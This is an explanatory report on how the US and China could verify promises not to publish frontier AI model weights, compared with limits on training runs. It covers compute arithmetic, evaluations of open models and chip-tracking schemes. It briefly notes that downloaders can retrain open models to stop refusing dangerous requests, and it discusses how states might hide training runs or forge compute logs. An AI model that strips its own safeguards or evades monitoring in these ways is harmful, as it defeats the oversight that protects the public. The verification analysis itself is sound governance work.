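# Verifying promises not to release AI model weights, compared with limits on training

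## What would each promise cover, and what does verifying it involve?

Systems such as ChatGPT run on AI models, which are very large files of numbers produced by training on text and other data. Some developers keep these files on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them for anyone to download. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the two governments spent much of 2026 talking about the dangers of the technology. They could promise each other that their most capable models will stay unpublished, or that their developers will limit the training of new ones. The first step in verifying either promise is detecting the act, which looks much easier for publishing because it is public, while training happens inside closed buildings. The later steps may be easier for a promise to limit training.

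### Weights, training runs and FLOP

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token, or fragment of text. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. During training, the developer's software compares each prediction with the token that came next and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. A training run is this whole process, which usually takes thousands of chips weeks or months. Developers then train the model further on conversations and on problems with checkable answers. This later training can also use a lot of computation, so an agreement that counted only the initial run would miss some of what makes a model capable.

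The usual measure of a training run's size is the computation it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication on a chip. A run's total is the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each can do per second, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the number of seconds they run. For example, 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and working at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, would perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP.

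Training compute can also be estimated from the model instead of the hardware. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of training text, so a model with 700 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needed about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. (Many recent models use only part of their weights on each token, which lowers the count.) Anyone who has the model file can count its weights, but the file doesn't include the number of training tokens, which is in the developer's records. A FLOP threshold is therefore hard to apply to a published model without those records.

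Whoever holds a model's weights can run and modify the model. Customers who use a model through a company's servers never hold the weights. They send and receive text, and the company can log the exchange, refuse it, close the account or withdraw the model. A developer loses all of these controls in an open-weight release, when it deliberately publishes the weights for anyone to download. With suitable chips, a downloader can retrain the model on a modest set of examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer will not know, and it cannot recall the copies. These releases are called "open-weight" rather than "open-source" because many developers who publish weights keep their training data and code private.

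### The two promises in their simplest form

Under a release commitment, a government would promise that nobody in its jurisdiction will publish the weights of a model above an agreed threshold, while under a training limit it would promise that nobody there will carry out a training run above an agreed threshold.

Under a promise not to release weights, a laboratory may train as large a model as it likes, use it internally and sell access to it. It may even give the weights privately to a customer or a ministry, since that is not publication. A training limit prevents models above a threshold from being trained, but developers may still publish any model below it.

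The threshold could be a quantity of FLOP or a level of capability, such as being able to give real help to someone planning a cyberattack. Capability is closer to what worries governments, but the two sides would have to agree on the tests, and a model's score depends a good deal on how hard the tester tries to elicit the ability. FLOP has a practical advantage for a training limit because engineers can count it during the run, before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

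"Jurisdiction" also needs careful definition, because both promises would have to cover what a country's companies do abroad as well as what happens on its territory. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, new American restrictions in November covered advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. A training limit that applied only within a country's borders would still let any laboratory with enough money train on rented chips abroad. A release commitment that covered only uploads from national territory would have a similar gap, because a company can publish a file from a server anywhere.

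### Five steps from event to response

Verification is the process by which one party judges whether another is keeping an agreement. It has to get through five questions:

1. Has an event of the forbidden kind happened? (Detection.)
2. Was the model, or the run, above the threshold?
3. Who is responsible for it? (Attribution.)
4. Does that person's or company's act count as the state breaking its promise?
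5. What does the other side do about it, and does it act soon enough to matter?

Suppose a file of 700 billion weights appears on a public model-sharing site under an unfamiliar account. Detecting the release takes almost no effort, because thousands of people will notice it. Sizing the model takes some work, and attributing it takes more, because the uploader may have renamed or altered it. Investigators would turn to a provenance test, which checks whether one model was derived from another. Even if the test links the file to a particular laboratory, the release may have been a leak, meaning that an insider, a customer or a thief published the weights without the developer's authorisation. Or it may have been a deniable upload, which the developer or its government wanted and arranged to look like someone else's act. The agreement would also have to settle whether uploads by a state-tolerated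 lab, a private developer whose conduct the government does not direct but chooses not to stop, count against the state. Copies will have spread widely before anyone resolves these questions.

With a forbidden training run, unlike a forbidden release, the hard part is detecting it and measuring its size. Satellite pictures may show a large new data centre drawing a great deal of power, but its chips could be answering customers' questions rather than training a model. If inspectors do establish that a run of 10^26 FLOP took place in a certain building, they can start with the building's owner to find out who was responsible, although a tenant may complicate matters. It would also be hard to pass off months of work on thousands of chips as an accident. And if inspectors find a run in its third week, the government can still stop it.

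Every step has to succeed, so the chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances at each step. Nobody has measured these chances, but invented figures can illustrate the comparison. Suppose a release commitment has a 99 per cent chance of detection, 90 per cent of settling the threshold, 80 per cent of attribution and 60 per cent of a firm judgement of breach. The product is 43 per cent. If a training limit has only a 50 per cent chance of detection, but 95, 95 and 90 per cent for the later steps, the product is 41 per cent. The example shows only that near-certain detection does not by itself make a promise verifiable, and that the comparison also depends on the steps after detection.

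### Checking with and without the other side's help

Unilateral verification uses satellites, intelligence and monitoring of the public internet, and needs no help from the state under suspicion. Cooperative verification needs that state's participation, through declarations, inspections or devices in data centres. Arms control has used both. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with each other's. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they also let inspectors into each other's missile sites. However, an inspector who can confirm what a data centre is doing may also learn things its owner wants to keep secret, which is a serious objection between commercial and military rivals.

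How much cooperation it takes to verify a promise depends largely on how hard it is to show that nobody broke it. A single downloadable copy proves that weights were released, but no single observation can prove that a training run did not happen, because it could have taken place in a building nobody was watching. Finding no violation is more reassuring when monitoring was more likely to catch one. Let p be the probability, before any monitoring, that the other side is cheating, and d the probability that monitoring would catch it. Ignoring false alarms, the probability of cheating falls to p(1 − d) / (1 − pd) if monitoring finds nothing. If p is 20 per cent, a year without a detection lowers the probability to about 1 per cent when d is 95 per cent, but only to about 15 per cent when d is 30 per cent.

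The chance of detecting a violation, d, is high for releases even without a state's cooperation, because weights that the public cannot find have hardly been published. For training, a state that wants others to believe its denials has to help them raise d by letting them in to inspect. But a release commitment can also require a government to prove a difficult negative. If a model from one of its laboratories turns up online, the government may need to show that it did not arrange the upload, and watching the internet will not settle that.

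### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Neither promise exists. The nearest thing is a series of meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, beginning with Trump's state visit to China on 13–15 May 2026. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the visit put AI questions on a more pragmatic footing. The mood in Washington remained competitive, and in June US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

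On 20 September, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, added that Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that this would help China catch up. Before that week's summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same; Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes the post. The summit in Washington then produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to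 establish AI communication channel* (2026), set the next exchange for November at the latest. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough, though analysts in the article valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

Bessent gave some details of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). "Release" here presumably means any launch, including one through a company's servers. Still, an exchange about testing could help a later agreement, since a capability threshold needs tests that both governments trust, and an incident channel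 is an obvious place to report a leak. The dialogue came without a commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Hours earlier, Trump had told the assembled leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported this, along with his remark that AI's "bad elements" need careful management. Xi asked for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's record of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism,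 as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) pointed out. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed on guardrails. That is hard to reconcile with the ministry's record, or with The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, which reported pledges of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

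The most concrete claim came a day later from Bessent, who told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. The Chinese ministry mentioned human control but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or decided which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, so nobody could yet verify the promise. In terms of the five steps, it has no threshold and no agreed definition of a breach.

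Neither government promises in any of these accounts to withhold weights or cap training. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, according to EconoTimes, but he is not reported to have named a threshold for either activity. Trump said on 20 November that the two countries could set safeguards together, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which cited CBS News. Bessent argued the same day that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Such objections apply mainly to a training limit, which would hold the leader back. A release commitment would let American companies keep training at full speed, so it might meet less resistance in Washington, although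 Trump's language about rules that "control and stifle" the technology is broad enough to cover it.

The next occasion is the summit of the G20 group of large economies, to be held near Miami on 14–15 December, according to *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026) by the Slovak news agency TASR. Trump and Xi expect to meet there for the fourth time in the year, with tariffs as the main unfinished business. Britain takes over the G20 presidency at the summit, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international AI safety "pact" by the leaders' meeting in Manchester in November 2027. He would need American and Chinese approval. According to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, he is expected to open private talks in the meantime and avoid any substantial move in Miami.

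## How easily can a public release of weights be seen and confirmed?

A developer that publishes a model wants people to find it, so an ordinary commercial release is the easiest case for anyone checking a release commitment. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. No agreement forbade this, but if one had, the other side would have known about the breach eleven days in advance.

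### From announcement to download

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July as a service on its own servers and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. It put up a holding page for them on Hugging Face, the largest Western site for sharing models. About seven hours before the release, 1,821 people had signed up on that page to be emailed when the weights were public (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3*, 2026). On 28 July, Lv reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Moonshot had published the weights and a technical report the day before (*Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026). The programmer and blogger Simon Willison gave the weights' size as 1.56 terabytes and noted that seven companies were already selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services (*moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026).

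Some developers publish through a file-sharing network such as BitTorrent, where no central site holds the file. Each downloader fetches pieces from other users and passes them on, and anyone can join using a short link that contains a fingerprint of the file. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral model this way in December 2023 by posting a bare link on X. A watcher can find these links on social media and in forums, as users do, then join the network, download the file and see the internet addresses of other computers sharing it.

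The time needed to get a copy depends on file size and connection speed. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, makes a file of about 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Downloading it on a 1-gigabit line takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. K3's files would take about 3.5 hours on the same line and 21 minutes on a 10-gigabit line. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the reporter Tony Peng as saying that published weights "are shared globally in minutes". For a model of this size, that is true only for people with very fast connections, but a few hours is still quick. Inspectors can't download the files any faster than everyone else, and nobody can recall the copies.

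### Reading and running the file

An observer can learn a model's size before the download finishes. Most open releases use the safetensors format, in which each file begins with a header that lists every block of weights, its dimensions and the type of number in it. Multiplying each block's dimensions and adding the results gives the total number of weights. A separate configuration file describes the architecture, or how the blocks fit together.

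K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in total, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. The model has 93 layers and 896 "experts", sub-networks that specialise during training. Only 16 experts process each token, so about 104 billion weights are active at a time.

File size alone would have misled an observer about how many weights K3 has. Its 1.56 terabytes come to about 0.56 bytes per weight, because Moonshot stores most of the weights in a compressed format of roughly four bits each. An observer who assumed one byte per weight would have counted 1.56 trillion weights, and one who assumed two bytes, which is also common, would have counted 0.78 trillion. A treaty that set its threshold in terabytes would be easy to evade by compression. A threshold based on the number of weights would be harder to evade, though a developer might publish only the changes to an already public model, which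 can fit in a much smaller file.

Running K3 takes more equipment than downloading it. NVIDIA tested the model on eight of its GB300 processors, which together have more than 2 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold all the weights. An ordinary PC can't run the model, as Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* pointed out, but any government and many companies could rent the hardware.

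The American government has already done this with several Chinese models, without the developers' help. Its testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how it examined a model from another Beijing company:

1. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent no queries to Z.ai's service.
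2. It chose the compressed version of the model that Z.ai itself seems to run for customers, and used the settings that Z.ai recommends.
3. It repeated two of the tests for which Z.ai had published scores, one in science and one in mathematics, and reproduced the results. This showed that compression and set-up errors had not noticeably weakened the model.
4. It then ran its own tests of general ability, hacking skill and safeguards.

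Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July. So an outside government can find a published model and produce a detailed technical report on it in about three weeks.

Models are harder to test before their weights are released. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested K3's hacking ability while Moonshot was still the only company running it. They published the results on 23 July, four days before the release, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only a selection of their tests. They based their overall estimate of K3's cyber capability on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, with 41 tasks on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models.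 According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI planned to test K3 in the same way as other open models once the weights were public.

### Which thresholds an outsider can check

If a release commitment applies above a certain number of weights, checking it takes minutes and leaves little room for argument. But the number of weights is a poor guide to danger. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at the upper end of the possible sizes for Anthropic's Claude Opus models, yet judged it at least four months behind the best closed models. A count would also treat K3 almost the same as its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is still in the 3-trillion class. Moonshot announced the new model in October and said it would release the weights by 4 November. According to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company described it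 as an upgraded K3 that used far more computation in the later stages of training.

Capability has to be tested, and the result depends on which capability the agreement names. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reported that, before the weights were released, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave K3 a score of 57 on its general index, three points below the leader. K3 was much further behind on hacking. In the joint assessment, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. None of its 41 ExploitBench attempts gained full control of the target, which the strongest models achieved about 20 times. K3 might therefore have been covered by a threshold based on general ability but not by one based on hacking.

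The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, plus or minus 0.9. In the joint assessment fifteen days later, it scored 24 per cent. A treaty threshold of 23 per cent would have caught GLM-5.2 only in the joint assessment. CAISI also found that the model's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Two governments testing the same weights could therefore reach different conclusions in good faith, unless they had agreed on every setting beforehand.

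These errors mostly make open models look less capable than they are. AISI thought its set-up slightly underestimated them because it had made no special effort to draw out their best performance. CAISI tested the models with their built-in refusals intact, although anyone with the weights can remove those refusals. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model is above a threshold, but a low score is weaker evidence that it is below.

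Moonshot removed data about hacking from K3.1 Pro's training material. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody outside the company had verified this. Outsiders could use the published weights to check the lower score and see how much hacking skill retraining restores, but they could not check the comparison, because only Moonshot has the other version. A treaty would also have to say whether the threshold applies to the model as published or to what a competent buyer of computing time could turn it into. China's draft export controls of October 2026, which cover AI tools for finding software flaws, raise a similar question.

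Training computation cannot be read from the file and has to be estimated. One rule counts six operations per active weight for each training token. K3 has 104 billion active weights, so by this rule it would pass the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP if it was trained on more than about 16 trillion tokens. But NVIDIA's page for the model, *Kimi-K3*, lists the size of the training text as "Undisclosed". With 15 trillion tokens, the initial run would have used just under 10^25 FLOP, and with 30 trillion, about 1.9 × 10^25. An observer who wrongly counted all 2.8 trillion weights as active would get a figure 27 times too high. The rule also leaves out the later stages of training, which Moonshot expanded for K3.1 Pro.

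An observer also cannot work out how much computation was used to train a model from the model's ability. Moonshot says that K3's design is about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, so an estimate based on older models could be far too high. A developer can also save computation through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of using restricted NVIDIA chips, and Digital Trends reported that the company had not publicly responded. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) mentioned distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak results in hacking and mathematics, but this is a guess.

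To determine whether a released model exceeded a FLOP threshold, an inspector would need the developer's records, or good intelligence about its chips and how long they ran. Verifying a training limit requires the same evidence. A release commitment with such a threshold therefore involves the hardest part of verifying a training limit, but only for published models.

### The case for open models as a place to cooperate

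In June 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, Kristy Loke, a research fellow who studies China's AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper wrote in The Wire China that open-weight models are an underexplored subject for cooperation between the United States and China. They considered the subject unusually promising because the models are open.

Loke and Casper's main argument is that checking an open model requires less trust. To learn whether a closed Chinese model meets a safety standard, American officials have to believe the company or persuade it to give them access, and Chinese officials have the same problem with closed American models. With an open model, researchers anywhere can download the weights and run the tests themselves. Loke and Casper add that both governments want open models to flourish, the United States for innovation and China for its industrial strategy,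 and that both would suffer if an accident or attack involving one provoked a public backlash. The risks also cross borders. China bans Hugging Face, yet 41 per cent of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies. Loke and Casper propose starting with a technical working group rather than a treaty. The group could later write shared standards for high-risk open models.

CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 supports the technical part of this argument, since CAISI needed nothing from Z.ai. It is less clear whether Beijing would accept the results. Several of CAISI's tests are private, including the software engineering test on which it rated GLM-5.2 well below what Z.ai had claimed. Chinese researchers have the same weights but cannot repeat the private tests. If CAISI published them, developers could train on the questions, and the scores would mean less. The two governments could write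 tests together and keep them secret from developers, but that would require some of the trust that open weights are supposed to make unnecessary.

Loke and Casper recognize that either side might use safety standards against the other. A Chinese reader might suspect this of an earlier American evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, because CAISI combined its findings on security with others on censorship, cost and market share. The measurements may still be correct, and a Chinese laboratory could rerun those that used public tests.

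That argument is about checking released models against a standard, where each published model can be tested. It doesn't carry over to a promise that certain models will stay unreleased. A government that keeps its promise publishes nothing above the threshold, so the other side has to judge compliance from the absence of such a release.

### Searching for something that should not be there

The strength of that judgement depends on how widely the watcher searches. Moonshot's model card links to both Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site, so a watcher would have to cover both. It would also have to follow file-sharing networks, forums in several languages, and companies that offer to run models for others. The watcher can narrow the search by size, since few uploads contain hundreds of billions of weights. The search would have to continue for as long as the promise lasted,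 because finding no release one month doesn't rule out a release the next.

A release of weights is more likely to be detected the more people have the file. Suppose each holder has a 1 per cent chance of mentioning it somewhere the verifier will notice. If ten people have the file, the chance that none of them does so is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. If 500 people have it, the chance falls to 0.99^500, which is less than 1 per cent. The calculation assumes that each person acts independently, so it understates how long a disciplined group could keep quiet. But release commitments are meant to stop models from reaching large numbers of strangers, for whom that assumption is more reasonable, and a release on that scale would be very hard to hide.

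Loke and Casper claim that open models are easy to inspect, but also describe them as spreading through "decentralized and often unmonitorable channels". These claims are compatible because outsiders can see that a model is public and test it, but cannot follow each copy or learn who is using it. For a release commitment, the first sighting is the evidence of a breach.

Some uploads would still be hard to interpret. An encrypted file on a public site looks like random data, and nobody without the key can tell that it contains a model. A watcher can open the file if the uploader publishes the key, but if the uploader sends the key only to chosen people, the upload is effectively a private transfer. Someone could also falsely claim that an ordinary file is a secret model from a leading laboratory. Running it would show whether it was as capable as claimed, but tracing an unsigned file to a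 developer needs other methods.

### Weights that change hands in private

Someone monitoring the public internet can see a model's weights only when anyone can download them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a spectrum from models for a company's internal use, through hosted services, to weights that anyone can download. Zhang also notes an intermediate form, in which people can download the weights if they meet certain conditions. If a company approves ten thousand applicants for such access, outsiders can see the web page but not the file, and the agreement would have to settle whether this counts as publication.

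A private transfer may leave no public trace. K3's weights would fit on a pocket-sized 2-terabyte drive, which a developer could give to its country's army, an allied government or an important customer to run on computers with no internet connection. The simplest commitment not to release weights permits such transfers, but they increase the number of places from which the weights could later escape, and the watcher may not know. If the two governments wanted to forbid private transfers too, they would have to rely on spies, informants and inspections, because they could no longer count on a public event to reveal a breach.

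The same is true when a developer runs its own model on servers in another country. The weights stay with the developer, at least officially. Outsiders can test what the service does, as the British and American institutes did with K3 before its release. But they cannot count the weights, and they usually cannot tell who controls the building or whether its owner has copied them. MacCarthy, who wants governments to be able to ban dangerous open models, argues that an American ban could reach Hugging Face and the big American cloud companies. He thinks the main problem is facilities and customers outside American jurisdiction, where cooperation with China is needed.

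If unrelated companies started selling access to a model that was supposed to be closed, a watcher could infer that its weights had moved, which would help detect both kinds of hidden transfer. Moonshot first let outsiders download K3's weights on 27 July, and several unrelated companies were selling access that day. Some closed developers license their models to cloud companies, however, so the watcher would need to know about those contracts before treating such sales as suspicious. Watching for sales also wouldn't reveal an army using a model on its own network.

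### What each side would no longer see

Open releases have regularly let the US government measure China's AI progress. CAISI, whose job includes assessing adversaries' AI systems, has done much of this work with weights that Chinese companies published. It tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at that time. It later estimated that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the best American models, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported. It found GLM-5.2 about equal to an American model released six months earlier. AISI used the same kind of access to estimate that recent open models lag by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability. It regards that gap as the time defenders have to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

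If China kept a promise not to publish its strongest models, these measurements would become much harder. American testers could still use any service the developer chose to sell, but the developer would control the conditions and could limit the number of questions or send known testers to a different version of the model. The two institutes ran only some of their tests for the K3 assessment of 23 July, which gives an idea of how much detail would be lost even without deception. If the developer kept the model for internal use, outside testers could not test it at all. Models below the threshold would still appear, and their technical reports would give some clues about the larger ones.

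China would lose less at first, because the strongest American models are already closed. Outsiders cannot count those models' weights, so thezvi could only give a range of possible sizes. But a commitment would also cover American companies that want to publish their weights. Meta, for example, plans to release the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2 model, according to MacCarthy. If that model were above the threshold, Chinese researchers would lose the chance to study its weights directly.

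If the two governments agreed to limit both training and the release of weights, inspectors would lose one way to check the training limit. A published model far more capable than its developer's declared training runs could explain would be a reason to ask questions, but the strongest models would no longer be published.

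## How would a limit on training be checked?

A training run isn't publicly visible the way a release of weights is, but it needs chips that have to be manufactured, housed and powered. A verifier would therefore look for the chips first and then try to find out what they are computing. How hard both tasks are depends on how large a run must be before the agreement forbids it.

### How many chips, and for how long

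Proposals for checking training usually measure computing power against NVIDIA's H100, a chip that can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In a training run it might reach about 40 per cent of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At this rate a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so 10,000 chips would need about 289 days and 100,000 chips about 29 days.

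A developer who wants to hide such a run can use many chips briefly or fewer chips for longer. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts and a major grid connection. A site with 10,000 chips needs about 14 megawatts, no more than many factories use, but its staff would have to keep the secret for more than nine months. With 1,000 chips the run would take almost eight years, and rivals would overtake the model long before training finished.

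*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives rough estimates of how small a site must be before other countries would struggle to find it. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. The table shows these estimates and the time that a site of each size would need.

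| H100 chips at the site | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Finding the site, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days | Starting to become difficult |

To finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, a developer needs about 8,000 H100 chips. If they are all in one place, intelligence agencies could probably find them. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a developer could break it with only about 80 chips, which fit into ten servers. So if governments lower the limit because smaller models have become dangerous, they also make it harder to check. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so an agreement would have to count "H100-equivalents" instead of chips.

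Shorter training runs also require more frequent inspections. Inspectors who came every 90 days would visit at least three times during a 289-day run, but a 29-day run could begin and end between two visits.

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommended tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Covert data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Chip production, however, depends on very few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these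 companies could record each chip before it reached a customer.

The next step is to check that the recorded chips stay where their owners say they are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research organisation, suggests checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture until destruction. The sample can be small. If a state had diverted 10,000 of a million registered chips, an inspector who asked to see 300 chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one diverted chip.

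This only works for registered chips, and many may not be registered. NVIDIA shipped about half a million H100s in 2023 and, by one estimate, 1.5 to 2 million in 2024, before anyone was tracking them for a treaty. China is also building its own chip industry, so TSMC's and NVIDIA's records would not cover all the chips Chinese laboratories use. China would have to admit inspectors to its factories, and the United States would have to give access to the American part of the supply chain in return.

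To track existing chips, the verifier would depend on declarations. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each government would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities and to register its location, chip types, quantities and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days in advance. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Hiding a cluster would itself breach these rules, so inspectors who found one would not need to prove that anyone had trained a model on it.

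Governments can look for undeclared chips at home through sales records, interviews with data centre technicians and police investigations. Scher and colleagues admit that these won't reassure the other side if a government deliberately undermines its own search. The other side would then have to rely on its own satellite and thermal images, data on electricity consumption, and spies. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites only as supplements, because a determined state could put a data centre underground or under water, or spread the chips over many small sites. But these precautions require more accomplices, such as contractors, who might reveal the secret, and few companies have ever built a data centre under water.

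Chips might one day report their own locations. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, a chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the time each answer takes limits how far away the chip can be. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip is at most 200 kilometres from a server if the signal and reply together take two milliseconds. The chip signs each answer with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could send the answers from somewhere else, so the method depends on protecting the key from an owner with physical access to the chip.

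### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who have found a data centre still have to establish what its chips are doing. Baker and colleagues list four claims that they would have to confirm:

1. The operator really did the work that it declared.
2. That work complied with the rules.
3. The declared chips did nothing else of any size.
4. There are no large clusters of undeclared chips.

A cheater will choose whichever claim is easiest to fake. The chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly the chance that the weakest of the four checks catches it, however thorough the other three are. For instance, a state that can hide 10,000 chips in a tunnel has no reason to forge the logs of its public data centres.

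The main way to check declared chips is to account for their time. The operator logs every large job, the number of chips it used and how long it ran. The verifier adds up the chip-days and compares them with the total the site could have supplied. A 100,000-chip site can supply 9 million chip-days in 90 days, about three times what a 10^26 FLOP run requires. If the logs account for 90 per cent of this time, the rest is equivalent to 10,000 chips running continuously, enough to complete a forbidden run in 289 days. The biggest sites need the most exact accounts, because the same percentage gap leaves more chips unaccounted for. At a 20,000-chip site, a 10 per cent gap leaves 2,000 chips, which would need about four years to complete the run.

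#### Re-running part of the work

An operator could write false logs, for example by recording a secret training run as customer service. To guard against this, the verifier can repeat some of the work. Baker and colleagues and the two MIRI reports all rely on a version of this method, which the researcher Yonadav Shavit worked out for training in 2023. It would go roughly as follows:

1. During the run, the operator saves copies of the weights at regular intervals, together with the training data and code.
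2. For each copy, the operator hands over a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters computed from the data. The string doesn't reveal the data, but the operator can't change the data later without producing a different string.
3. The verifier picks some intervals at random after the strings are in its hands.
4. On computers that both sides trust, the verifier starts from the saved weights, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next saved copy.

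Repeating part of a training run won't give exactly the same results, because small differences in how chips round and order their calculations add up, so the two sides have to agree on a tolerance. The verifier needs to repeat only a small part of the run. If an operator divided a run of 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 intervals and falsified 500 of them, a verifier who repeated 60 intervals chosen at random would have less than a 5 per cent chance of missing every false one. The test would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 17 days on 1,000 chips.

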